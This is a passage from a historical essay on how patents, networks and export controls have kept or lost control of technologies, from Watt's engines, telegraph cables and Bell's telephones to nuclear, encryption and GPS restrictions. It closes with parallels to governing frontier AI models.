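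Nuvolari attributes the improvement mainly to this sharing. Investors often owned parts of several mines, so they gained if all of them saved coal, and engineers could use the published results to win their next job. Cornish engineers obtained only 14 of the 873 British steam engine patents granted between 1750 and 1852, even though Cornwall had the country's most active engineering community. But the copper industry was growing quickly in the same years, and new mines needed new engines, so sharing probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

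The sharing also depended on the patent's expiry. The standard Cornish engine was a Watt engine that used high-pressure steam but kept the condenser, so before 1800 its builders would have needed Watt's permission. For 31 years the patent gave Watt a say over who could build the most efficient pumping engines, even if Selgin and Turner are right that fear of explosions did more than the patent to delay high-pressure steam.

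### Submarine cables and gutta-percha

A submarine telegraph cable needs insulation that lasts for years in salt water. According to Invention & Technology's *The Cable Under The Sea*, the best material was gutta-percha, the hardened sap of a tree that grew only in Malaya, Borneo and Sumatra. It insulated even better in cold, deep water, and no other material could match it for about seventy years.

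British companies took the lead in submarine cables because they had the complementary assets, although they were not the only ones who knew how to insulate wires with gutta-percha. A British surgeon sent samples of the material to England in 1843, but Werner Siemens, a Prussian officer, found a lasting way to coat wires with it in 1847, according to the history of science magazine *Distillations*. Headrick and Griset (2001), in *Submarine Telegraph Cables*, explain that Britain had more advanced industry and more capital to invest, along with a merchant fleet and an empire that supplied customers. In 1864 London's Gutta Percha Company merged with a cable manufacturer, so one firm made both the insulation and the finished cable.

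The British government helped pay for the network because it needed fast communication with its colonies. According to King's Collections' *Submarine telegraphs*, the government underwrote a cable from Suez to Karachi after the Indian uprising of 1857, although most telegraph traffic was private business. In 1902 a cable across the Pacific completed the "All Red Line", a route around the world that came ashore only in British territory, which mapmakers usually colored red. Britain could then reach its main colonies without relying on cable stations that foreign governments controlled.

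Britain also used its position in the cable network against Germany. On August 5, 1914, the day after Britain declared war, a British ship cut Germany's cables in the English Channel, leaving Germany to rely on radio and other countries' cables. In 1917 the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany proposed an alliance with Mexico, passed through London on its way to Washington, and British codebreakers read it. Cutting Germany off was an early example of what Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, though it also depended on naval power. Reading the telegram was an example of their panopticon effect, in which a state learns from the traffic passing through a hub it controls.

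Britain's commercial control lasted much longer in some places than in others. On the North Atlantic, British companies faced growing competition from American, French and German firms after the 1880s. Since cables still needed gutta-percha insulation, these rivals must have been able to buy either the material or finished cable, so gutta-percha was a weaker chokepoint than its scarcity suggests. Elsewhere, the British group Eastern and Associated stayed dominant until the 1920s. Radio then offered an alternative to cables, and in the 1930s the Depression and competition from shortwave radio almost bankrupted the cable companies.

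### The telephone under Bell's patents

Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, and the company that owned his patents went into business the next year. Its strongest early rival was Western Union, the dominant American telegraph company. The Bell company sued Western Union for patent infringement, and in 1879 Western Union agreed to leave the telephone business for seventeen years. *Universal Service* (Mueller, 1997) describes the monopoly that followed and the competition after it ended.

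Bell's telephones cost about $4 each to make. Bell refused to sell them and instead leased them to its local companies for $14 a year each, a cost the companies passed on to customers. Hundreds of towns wanted cheaper service, and many entrepreneurs tried to supply it illegally. In 1884 a company in Utica, New York, had 300 subscribers at less than half of Bell's rates before Bell shut it down with a lawsuit. Around the same time, an Indiana farmer named John Crump bought telephones from Canada to connect his house to a tenant's. Bell's agents confiscated the telephones, even though Bell had no line nearby.

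Many other people had no telephone company to buy from. Bell modeled its network on the telegraph and concentrated on connecting businesses in large cities. In 1895 rural areas had 63% of the American population but only 3% of Bell's subscribers. Only about half of towns with 2,500 to 10,000 people had a telephone exchange, the office where operators connected calls. Mueller argues that small exchanges were cheaper and technically easier to run at the time, because the cost per subscriber rose as an exchange grew. Bell's defenders have often said the opposite, that such places cost more to serve.

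### Competition between separate networks

Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Of the independent companies counted in 1902, more than a thousand had opened within about four years after the patents expired. Mueller's figures show how quickly the independents grew. The first column of telephones includes independents that had connected to Bell, and the independent figures for 1894 and 1897 are estimates.

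| Year | Telephones on Bell's network | Telephones on separate independent networks | Independent networks' share | Towns and cities over 5,000 people with competing exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1894 | 266,000 | 15,000 | 5% | 2% |
| 1897 | 415,000 | 100,000 | 19% | 23% |
| 1902 | 1.40 million | 0.97 million | 41% | 55% |
| 1904 | 2.40 million | 1.35 million | 36% | 60% |
| 1907 | 3.96 million | 2.28 million | 37% | 57% |

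Bell owned about half of the country's telephones in 1907 and independents owned the rest, according to another count in Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*.

The average monthly rate for local service also fell by more than half between 1894 and 1900, and Bell sometimes offered service for $1 a month, or for free, where it was losing customers. In Indianapolis, Bell had 2,286 subscribers in 1898. A competitor then entered at about half of Bell's rates. By 1906 the competitor had 9,354 subscribers, and Bell had grown to 7,670.

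A 1909 study by AT&T, by then Bell's parent company, found 11.2 telephones per 100 people in 27 cities with competition and 8.2 in 12 cities without it. Independents could choose which cities to enter, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. New York never had a competing network, yet its subscribers more than doubled in the four years after Bell introduced cheaper plans for light users in 1894. Bell may have cut prices there partly to discourage competitors, so the threat of entry could have benefited customers even in a monopoly city.

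A serious drawback of competition was that customers of one network couldn't call customers of the other. When an independent in Mount Sterling, Kentucky, asked in 1894 to connect to Bell's long-distance lines, Bell refused, as it did other requests. But many independents didn't want to connect either. In 1896 Ohio's association of independents persuaded a small telephone company in Norwalk to drop a lawsuit that might have forced Bell to connect. The association's members had built lines to dozens of small towns that Bell didn't reach, and if Bell's customers could call those towns, fewer people would need an independent telephone.

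Mueller argues that telephone service spread faster because rival companies refused to connect their networks. Each had to build its own lines and sign up more people to make its network worth joining. His evidence for rapid growth is strong, though cheaper equipment and rising incomes also helped. Because the networks were separate, many businesses had to pay for two telephones, and other people could reach only part of their town.

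The independents could survive alongside a larger network because 95% of calls went no farther than fifty miles. A shopkeeper in a small Ohio town gained far more from reaching nearby farms than from reaching Boston. In Arthur's model, Bell's national lead added little to the value of such a customer's telephone, so it didn't tip the local market.

### How Bell regained control

When Theodore Vail returned to run AT&T in 1907, he began connecting Bell's network to independent telephone companies that didn't compete with it directly, and let them keep their own equipment. Bell generally continued to shut out those that did compete. The share of noncompeting independents' telephones that could connect to Bell rose from 25% in early 1907 to 89% by the start of 1914. Each independent that joined Bell's network left fewer people for the remaining competitors' customers to call.

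Bell also cut long-distance rates in Ohio, where it faced one of the strongest independent networks. Its traffic there grew by 53% and its revenue fell by only 12%, and the competitor's owner soon decided to sell. In other places Bell bought competing exchanges. Among Bell's exchanges in towns and cities of over 5,000 people, the share that faced a competitor fell from 59% at the start of 1907 to 37% in October 1913.

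These purchases led the federal government to threaten an antitrust case. On December 19, 1913, AT&T vice president Nathan Kingsbury sent the attorney general a letter, now known as the Kingsbury Commitment, promising that AT&T would sell its controlling stake in Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies, and open its long-distance lines to independent exchanges.

The last promise applied only to calls between exchanges more than fifty miles apart, which left out almost all calls. An independent had to build a line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay ten cents per call on top of the normal charge. Its customers could then call Bell's customers but couldn't receive calls from them. Mueller found no sizable independent that used these terms, and the number of independent telephones connected to Bell grew more slowly after 1913 than before.

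The ban on purchases had more effect, but it only slowed the move toward monopoly. By 1916, Bell had almost three times as many subscribers in Buffalo, New York, as its independent competitor. The competitor advertised its lower rates and installed automatic switching, yet people kept moving to Bell. In nearby Jamestown, the same company was ahead and Bell lost ground. Each town tipped toward the network that was already larger, which is close to what Arthur's model predicts. The two companies then traded territories, giving each a monopoly in its own area.

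Many customers welcomed such mergers. In Los Angeles, where the two networks were almost the same size, residents voted 63,194 to 14,921 in 1915 to make the companies connect their customers to each other. An engineer had already estimated that running the connection would cost about a third of the companies' combined revenue, and the city pushed them to merge instead. In 1921 Congress allowed telephone companies to merge with regulators' approval, and by 1934 the federal regulator had approved 271 of 274 acquisitions, according to History of Computer Communications. Broadband Breakfast puts Bell's share of American telephones at 83% in 1939.

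### Did networks last longer than knowledge?

Control of a network is likely to last longer than control of knowledge. Once a textile worker had taught Americans to build a spinning machine, Britain could not take that knowledge back. A telegraph or telephone company, by contrast, has to carry every new message, so it can refuse a customer at any time.

Bell provides the best comparison of patents and networks because it relied on both. Its patents gave it a near-total monopoly for about fourteen years after the Western Union settlement, but within thirteen years of that monopoly ending, competitors owned about half of the country's telephones. Bell's network helped it win back most of the market, and it stayed dominant until a court settlement broke it up in the 1980s, even though a 1956 settlement had opened its patents to others.

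But Bell also had by far the largest network in 1894, and independents still competed with it. It regained control only after it connected with some of them and bought others, and after regulators came to prefer a single company. Its money and political support may have mattered as much as its network. The cable companies used the same technology and insulator everywhere, but they stayed dominant for decades longer outside the North Atlantic, probably because the empire supplied much of their business there.

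It is also hard to compare how long each form of control lasted. Watt's and Bell's patents ended on dates set by law, so we can't tell from them how long either owner could have kept control under a longer patent. The British machinery bans remained law for over a century, but people evaded them from the start. Secrecy has no fixed end, and Jeremy found that it persisted in the British cotton industry long after the bans had ended.

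These four cases support the idea that networks can give longer-lasting control than patents or export bans, but they can't show how often this happens. They are famous partly because the leaders kept control long enough for historians to notice, so they make networks look more durable than they are on average. Sony's Betamax recorders also had a network of users, but Sony quickly lost its lead.

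## Case histories of controls imposed for security: nuclear technology, encryption and satellite navigation

Britain banned exports of textile machinery mainly to protect its own factories, whereas the United States restricted nuclear technology, encryption and satellite navigation after the Second World War because its enemies could use them to do harm. All three technologies had peaceful uses, so the restrictions also affected electricity companies, online shoppers and ship captains.

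### The McMahon Act and Britain's bomb

In 1941 Britain became the first country to decide to build an atomic bomb, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. It couldn't spare the steel or skilled workers during the war, so its scientists joined the American Manhattan Project under a 1943 agreement. British leaders expected the partnership to continue in peacetime, but in August 1946 the United States adopted the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act, which cut off even close allies from American nuclear information. The act restricted civilian as well as military data, with a maximum penalty of death for violations.

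Senator McMahon's original bill had allowed some scientific exchange with other countries. While Congress was considering it, the public learned that Canada had uncovered a network of Soviet spies, including a British physicist who had worked on the wartime project in Montreal. Congress then tightened the bill and changed the title of one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

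The Act came too late to keep the most important secrets from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had already gathered information on the bomb for the Soviets. The US government had also published an official account of the Manhattan Project in August 1945. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

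American officials also tried to create a chokepoint by secretly buying up the world's high-grade uranium, but the Soviet Union got enough anyway. Its test of a bomb in August 1949 surprised most American planners. One war plan had assumed the US monopoly would probably last until 1956. Two of President Roosevelt's science advisers had come much closer in 1944, when they warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

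Britain had to repeat work that its own scientists had helped to do. In January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb. The UK government's *What's the Context?* (2022), a history of the decision, says that Britain could not afford the project and that the ministers responsible for spending were not at the meeting. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, and the two countries did not agree on lasting cooperation until 1958. The British engineer Leonard Owen, quoted in the UK Defence Journal, nevertheless thought the Act was "probably one of the best things that happened" because it made Britain work independently.

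If the Act's supporters wanted fewer countries to have their own bomb programs, the Act may have backfired by encouraging Britain to build a bomb. But British ministers had leaned toward building one since August 1945, a year before the Act, so they might have done so anyway.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

While Congress was writing the McMahon Act, the United States was offering to give up its monopoly. In March 1946 a group of experts that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led Los Alamos, proposed a United Nations agency that would own the world's uranium and run every step that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still build nuclear power plants, using fuel from the agency. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. It left mining to private companies, promised swift punishment for violators, and removed the Security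 Council veto that the Soviet Union could have used to block that punishment.

Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would first have to let outsiders survey its nuclear resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. If the arrangement broke down halfway, the Americans would know where the Soviet uranium and factories were and would still have their bombs. The Soviet counterproposal shifted the risk to the United States by requiring every country to destroy its atomic weapons within three months, at a time when only the United States had any.

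Zaidi and Dafoe argue that inspection was an even harder problem. Inspectors would have needed wide access to the Soviet Union to convince the Americans that it had no secret bomb program, but the Americans could also have used the inspectors' findings to choose bombing targets. Support was also weak on both sides. Stalin was determined to have his own bomb, and many American officials thought they could stay ahead in an arms race. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy probably wouldn't have saved the plan. In December 1946 ten countries voted for it, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

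The plan might have given many countries nuclear power without nuclear weapons. But it asked the Soviet Union to expose its only means of ending the American monopoly before the United States gave anything up. A leader that offers to share a technology faces the same difficulty whenever its rivals can't be sure it will follow through.

### Nuclear power in exchange for inspections

After the Soviet and British tests, secrecy could no longer preserve an American monopoly. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a program to help other countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and research. Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021) notes that the proposal led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful uses and inspects nuclear sites. Congress loosened the McMahon Act in 1954 so that the United States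 could supply countries that accepted its conditions.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, turned this exchange into a general rule. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognized their right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and Article VI committed all members to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

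The treaty also gave legal status to an early lead. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. China qualified by about two years. India first tested in 1974, so it can join only as a country without nuclear weapons and would have to give up its arsenal first.

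The treaty had 191 parties in 2026, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). More than eighty years after the first test, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. These are the original five; India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty; and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. Many other countries could have built a bomb but did not. The treaty is probably part of the reason, although alliances, cost and American pressure also discouraged them.

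The five original nuclear powers have not disarmed. Kristensen and Korda estimate in *World nuclear forces* (2026) that the nine nuclear-armed countries had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026 (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). In May, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed for the third time in a row to agree on a joint statement at their regular review.

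Nuclear power has spread further than nuclear weapons. The IAEA's *In Operation & Suspended Operation* (2026) lists 415 working power reactors in 31 countries as of January 2026, half of them in the United States, China and France. Bangladesh became the 32nd in November, when its first reactor began supplying electricity on a trial basis. Of these 32 countries, 25 have no nuclear weapons.

That is still fewer than one in seven of the treaty members without nuclear weapons. Article IV allows the others to use nuclear energy but doesn't fund reactors. Some don't want nuclear power, and many can't afford it. The Bangladeshi plant needed Russian technology and financing, and its two reactors will cost about 1.39 trillion taka, according to *Rooppur nuclear plant feeds national grid for first time* (2026).

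Article IV also has a technical weakness, because a country can acquire most of what it needs for a bomb while describing its program as civilian. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors and uranium bombs rely on. The centrifuges that raise that share to between 3% and 5% for most power reactors can also raise it to the roughly 90% used in weapons. Iran has enriched uranium to near weapons grade and says its program is peaceful. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and by May 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors back into them. In October, Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) described Iran as undecided about staying in the treaty.

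### India and the nuclear suppliers

In 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States had supplied heavy water to run it, both for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on a list of sensitive goods and on conditions for selling them. From 1992 its members generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to any country that the Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't recognise as a nuclear-weapon state, unless inspectors could visit all of its nuclear sites. India wouldn't agree to that because it made weapons at some of them.

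The restrictions did not stop India's weapons program, and India tested more bombs in 1998, but they did limit the country's electricity supply. India had to design most of its own reactors and ran short of uranium, so by the mid-2000s many of them were running well below capacity.

In 2008 the group exempted India from the rule. The United States needed the exemption for its own nuclear deal with India, according to NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit. India agreed to open its civilian sites to inspectors but kept its weapons and stayed out of the treaty. Supporters wanted closer relations with India and more inspections. Critics objected that India was getting much of the benefit other countries had received for giving up nuclear weapons. Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons and is outside the treaty, got no exemption. In this case, access depended partly on a country's value to the suppliers,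 as well as on the danger it posed.

A country that relies on foreign fuel may want its own enrichment plant in case suppliers cut it off, but that plant could also make material for bombs. The IAEA opened a fuel bank in Kazakhstan in 2017 to weaken this argument for enrichment. The bank holds up to 90 metric tons of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fill one large reactor. A country can buy from it if political events have interrupted its normal supply and it is meeting its inspection obligations. The bank can supply a country in an emergency, but it is too small to replace a supplier for long, and the IAEA decides who qualifies.

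### Does civilian nuclear aid spread weapons?

The case for restricting civilian nuclear aid is stronger if that aid makes weapons more likely. Political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested this in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), using data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. He found that countries receiving such aid were more likely to start a weapons program and to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. The risk rose even when the aid consisted of training scientists.

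Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, comes to a different conclusion about nuclear power plants. He counts 28 countries that had built or were building a power reactor and never pursued weapons. He also compares how often countries with and without reactors started weapons programs between 1954 and 2000. In the table below, a country-year is one country observed for one year, and the numbers of programs are calculated from his percentages.

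| Situation | Country-years | Weapons programs started | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

The risk of a weapons program looks slightly lower for countries with a working reactor, but more than twice as high if reactors under construction count too. The second comparison depends on only four weapons programs, including Iran's, which began while war had halted construction of its reactor. Miller also ran nine statistical models, most of which allowed for differences such as wealth, industry and military threats. He found no clear link between power reactors and weapons programs in any of them, though the estimated effect in seven was a lower risk. With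 only 15 weapons programs in the data, the models could miss a moderate effect in either direction.

Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right because they measured different things. Fuhrmann's agreements include research reactors and training, while Miller counted only reactors for generating electricity. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. The choice matters because the plutonium for India's first bomb came from a research reactor, a type Miller left out. Governments already interested in weapons may also have been more eager to sign agreements, which would make the aid look more dangerous than it was.

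Miller thinks that a nuclear power program makes a bomb easier to build but harder to hide, because it attracts inspectors and spies. It also gives a country more to lose, since foreign suppliers can stop selling it fuel and parts. Governments created many of these restraints because they feared that nuclear power would spread weapons. His results therefore support supplying a technology under inspection, but we can't infer from them what would happen if suppliers dropped the conditions.

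### Encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the 1990s, US law classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a license to export it. Officials worried that foreign governments, terrorists and criminals would use it to hide from American intelligence agencies. But people also needed it to protect their passwords and credit card numbers on the early web.

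American companies responded by making weaker "export grade" versions of their products. The export versions of web browsers typically used 40-bit keys, and the domestic versions used 128-bit keys. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so an attacker who tries every one needs at most

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion attempts for the export version, and 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ for the domestic one.

A hundred computers that each tested a million keys per second could try every 40-bit key, the length used in the export version of the Netscape browser, in about three hours. Trying every 128-bit key, the length used in the domestic version, would take them about 10²³ years. In 1995 a researcher in France broke a message from the export version in eight days, using computers he had access to at work. Many people besides American intelligence agencies could therefore break the weaker encryption. Many Americans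 also used the weaker versions of software because they were easier to download.

Foreigners could get strong encryption despite American export controls. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for years over possible illegal exports, then dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. His supporters also printed the source code in books, which they could export legally, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages and turned them back into software. Programmers in other countries could also write strong encryption themselves, since the mathematics was public.

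In January 2000 the US government let companies sell strong encryption to most private customers abroad after a single review. By then the restrictions were hurting American software companies with little benefit to national security, according to an article in Solicitors Journal (2026). The security benefit is hard to check because intelligence agencies don't publish what they learned. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so the weak versions sold abroad may have let the agencies read messages for years. The controls were least useful against careful enemies, who could install PGP.

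The export rules were meant to protect American security, but the weak encryption they produced was still exposing Americans to attack in 2015, fifteen years after the rules were relaxed. Many websites and browsers still supported export-grade encryption so that they could communicate with old software. That year researchers discovered two flaws, which they named FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker intercept the first messages between a browser and a website and alter them so that the two used an export-grade key. The attacker could then break the key. The White House's website had been among those at risk from FREAK.

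### The degraded civilian GPS signal

The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS), whose satellites broadcast precise time signals. A receiver works out its position from how long the signals take to arrive. Civilians could use GPS for free, but until May 2000 the military deliberately added errors to the civilian signal to keep enemies from using it to guide weapons. Under this practice, called selective availability, civilian receivers were typically accurate to within about 100 meters. Military receivers had keys that let them remove the errors.

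This was an early form of tiered access. A ship in the open ocean could tolerate an error of 100 meters, but a driver in a city might appear to be on the wrong street, and a captain entering a narrow harbor couldn't rely on the reported position.

Civilians found a way around the errors. A ground station at a precisely known location can compare that location with the one GPS gives, calculate the error, and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard ran a network of these stations for ships, even though another part of the US government was adding the errors. A capable enemy could have done the same within its own territory. During the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991, the US military switched the errors off because it didn't have enough military receivers and many of its troops were using civilian ones.

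On May 1, 2000, President Clinton ended the practice of degrading the civilian GPS signal, and civilian receivers became about ten times as accurate overnight. His administration said the military could now block GPS in a particular region during a conflict, so it no longer needed to degrade the signal worldwide. This is a rare case of a gatekeeper lifting a broad restriction after finding a narrower way to deal with the danger.

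Other powers still built their own systems. The Soviet Union had started launching GLONASS satellites in 1982 for its own military. The European Union approved the money for Galileo in 2002, and China completed its worldwide BeiDou system in 2020. European and Chinese leaders wanted a system that the United States couldn't switch off in a crisis. Poor accuracy can't have been the main reason for their investments, because the civilian GPS signal had already improved in 2000. Most new phones now use several of these systems at once, so civilians have gained accuracy and reliability, and the United States has lost much of its power to deny satellite navigation to others.

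### Physical materials and copied software

Nuclear controls have lasted much longer than the encryption controls, largely because a bomb needs material that is difficult to make. For inspection purposes, the IAEA assumes that about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form could be enough for one bomb, and each additional bomb needs about as much again. Anyone with a copy of the encryption program PGP can make more copies for almost nothing, without a factory that inspectors could monitor.

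Physical controls can also be evaded. Centrifuge plants are smaller and use far less electricity than the enrichment plants of the 1940s, which makes them easier to hide. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from his workplace in the Netherlands. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Buyers still had to obtain special metals and precision parts, which gave governments opportunities to detect and stop them. Libya gave up its program in 2003, soon after Western governments intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts.

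For AI, the closest parallel to enrichment is training a frontier model, which takes huge amounts of chips and electricity. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. By that measure, a few governments could control AI training more easily than they control nuclear technology. Belfield's argument would weaken if better methods let developers reach the same results with much less computing power, or spread the training over many small sites.

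Zaidi and Dafoe point to other differences between nuclear technology and AI. Governments ran the early nuclear programs, whereas private companies lead in AI and already sell it throughout the economy. A nuclear test is also easier to detect from abroad than a new AI model. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little to its security, but there might be no such limit on the value of better AI. If so, rivals would have less reason to accept an agreement that left them behind.

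Once training is finished, the way a developer releases a model matters more. A model that people can use only through an API resembles GPS, because the supplier keeps running the equipment, but the API gives the supplier even more control. GPS satellites broadcast to everyone and their operator can't tell who is receiving the signal, while an AI company can see each account's requests and refuse service to a single customer. When Anthropic disabled two models worldwide in June 2026, reportedly because of a US export directive, its customers had no copies they could run themselves. Europe and China built their own navigation systems to avoid that kind of dependence.

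An open-weight model is closer to PGP, since nobody can recall the copies. The comparison is strongest for small models, because PGP ran on an ordinary home computer. The largest open-weight models need expensive chips, so controls on hardware can still limit who runs them and how widely.

A closed model could also become like PGP if someone stole its weights. The Solicitors Journal article points out that the thief would need a lot of hardware to run a frontier model, but the governments that worry security officials most have that hardware. The article adds that open models often match closed ones within months and need less computing power, so a well-funded criminal might eventually run one locally with abilities that companies now restrict. The United States had more than a decade before most of its rivals had worldwide alternatives to GPS, but a restriction on an AI model may have much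 less time to work.

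## Natural experiments on opening, closing and regulating a technology

Nobody can observe the 1990s without export controls on encryption, or the 1780s without Watt's patent, so historians can only argue about what would have happened. In a natural experiment, a change affects some inventions but not similar ones, so economists can use the unaffected inventions to estimate what would have happened without the change.

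### How the comparison works

In 1956 the Bell telephone company had to let other companies use its existing patents for free. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured the effect by counting how often later patents cited Bell's. A new patent lists the earlier patents it builds on, so more citations suggest that more people were inventing things with Bell's technology.

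Patents attract fewer citations as they age, so comparing Bell's patents alone before and after the decree would be misleading. Watzinger and colleagues therefore matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 patents from other companies from the same year and field, with the same number of early citations. The table shows average yearly citations per patent, calculated from their estimates and excluding citations by a patent's own owner. The second period starts in 1955 because Bell offered to license its patents in 1954, so other companies could already expect the change.

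| | 1949–1954 | 1955–1960 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell's patents | 0.179 | 0.135 | −0.044 |
| Similar patents of other companies | 0.183 | 0.119 | −0.064 |

Both groups declined, but Bell's patents declined less. The estimated effect of opening them is the difference between the two changes:

(0.135 − 0.179) − (0.119 − 0.183) = 0.020 citations per patent per year.

Without the decree, Bell's patents would have received about 0.115 citations a year each, so opening them raised citations by about 17%. This assumes that citations to the two groups of patents would have fallen by the same amount without it. Citations to the two groups did move together before the decree, but researchers can't observe how many Bell's patents would have received afterward if it had never happened.

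Citations are also an imperfect measure of access. Patent examiners add some of them, and an inventor may patent something that nobody ever makes. Citations are better evidence of whether inventors could build on a technology than of whether ordinary people could buy it.

### Who used Bell's patents

The US government had sued in 1949 to separate AT&T, Bell's parent company, from Western Electric, which made its equipment. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell's laboratories, lobbied against the separation. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to stay out of every industry except telecommunications and give free licenses to 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents. Bell had previously charged licensees 1% to 6% of the price of whatever they sold.

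Citations to Bell's patents from individual inventors and from young companies with few patents rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for everyone else. These newcomers made only a third of the citations but accounted for about 70% of the increase. Before the decree, Bell had preferred to trade licenses with companies that had useful patents, and startups had little to trade.

The industries that responded included measuring instruments, audio and video equipment, and motor vehicles. Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's local telephone companies still bought equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. One witness told Congress that permission to manufacture was useless "if there is no market in which you can sell the product". In Teece's terms, the government had opened the invention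 but left the complementary asset, the telephone network, under Bell's control.

To check whether a boom in electronics had made Bell's patents more useful at about the time of the decree, Watzinger and colleagues looked at General Electric, Westinghouse and two other large companies that already had licensing deals with Bell. A boom should have led these companies to cite Bell's patents more, but they didn't. The published paper, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), also found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. A summary from the American Economic Association, *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), gives an upper bound of $5.8 billion for the value of the additional patents, which assumes that nobody would have made those inventions without the decree.

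It is unclear whether another company would react as Bell did. Bell built on its own patents slightly less after the decree, but the decline was smaller than the increase among other companies. As a regulated monopoly, Bell could expect a steady return and had little reason to cut research. A company without that protection might have cut back much more.

### Permission, price and training

Bell had already opened its most important invention, the transistor, to other companies four years earlier. Its laboratories had developed this small switch and amplifier in 1947, and it replaced bulky vacuum tubes. In 1952 Bell offered a license to any company that paid a $25,000 advance on royalties, perhaps to look cooperative during the lawsuit. It also held a nine-day course for engineers from almost 40 companies. Sony, then a small and struggling Japanese company, took a license in 1953 and had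 sold large numbers of pocket radios by the end of the decade.

Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, used the same matching method and found that citations to the transistor patents rose by about 135% relative to the comparison group. Citations did not rise again when the royalty fell to zero in 1956. For companies that could afford $25,000, permission to use the transistor on standard terms seems to have mattered more than the price.

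Companies that attended the course increased their inventing the most relative to their earlier levels, but most of the additional patents came from companies that hadn't attended. The main doubt is that no other invention was closely comparable to the transistor. Nagler and colleagues could match only 72 patents, and the comparison group's most cited patent was for a television device, which was important but had far fewer uses. They also can't tell whether open licensing produced new inventions or only brought them forward by a few years.

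### German chemistry in American hands

During the First World War, the United States confiscated the American patents of German companies, which had dominated the more advanced parts of chemistry. From 1919 to 1926, it licensed 727 of the chemical patents to American firms without the owners' consent. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) compared 336 narrow fields of chemistry in which American firms received at least one license with about 6,900 related fields in which they received none. American inventors obtained 0.151 more patents a year in each licensed field, an increase of about 24% relative to the average field's 0.619.

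The increase took a long time and was strongest after 1931. The patent office usually needed two or three years to grant a patent, so inventors were applying in large numbers from about 1929, six to nine years after most of the licensing. American firms had received the right to make German products but often didn't know how. DuPont's first batches of indigo dye came out green. Winthrop Chemical had acquired the drugmaker Bayer's American machines as well as its patents, but it couldn't work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell, because the German supervisors had been jailed or deported. The patents also left out important steps. BASF had described the temperatures and pressures for its ammonia process, but not how to prepare the catalyst, and American firms needed nearly a decade to reproduce it.

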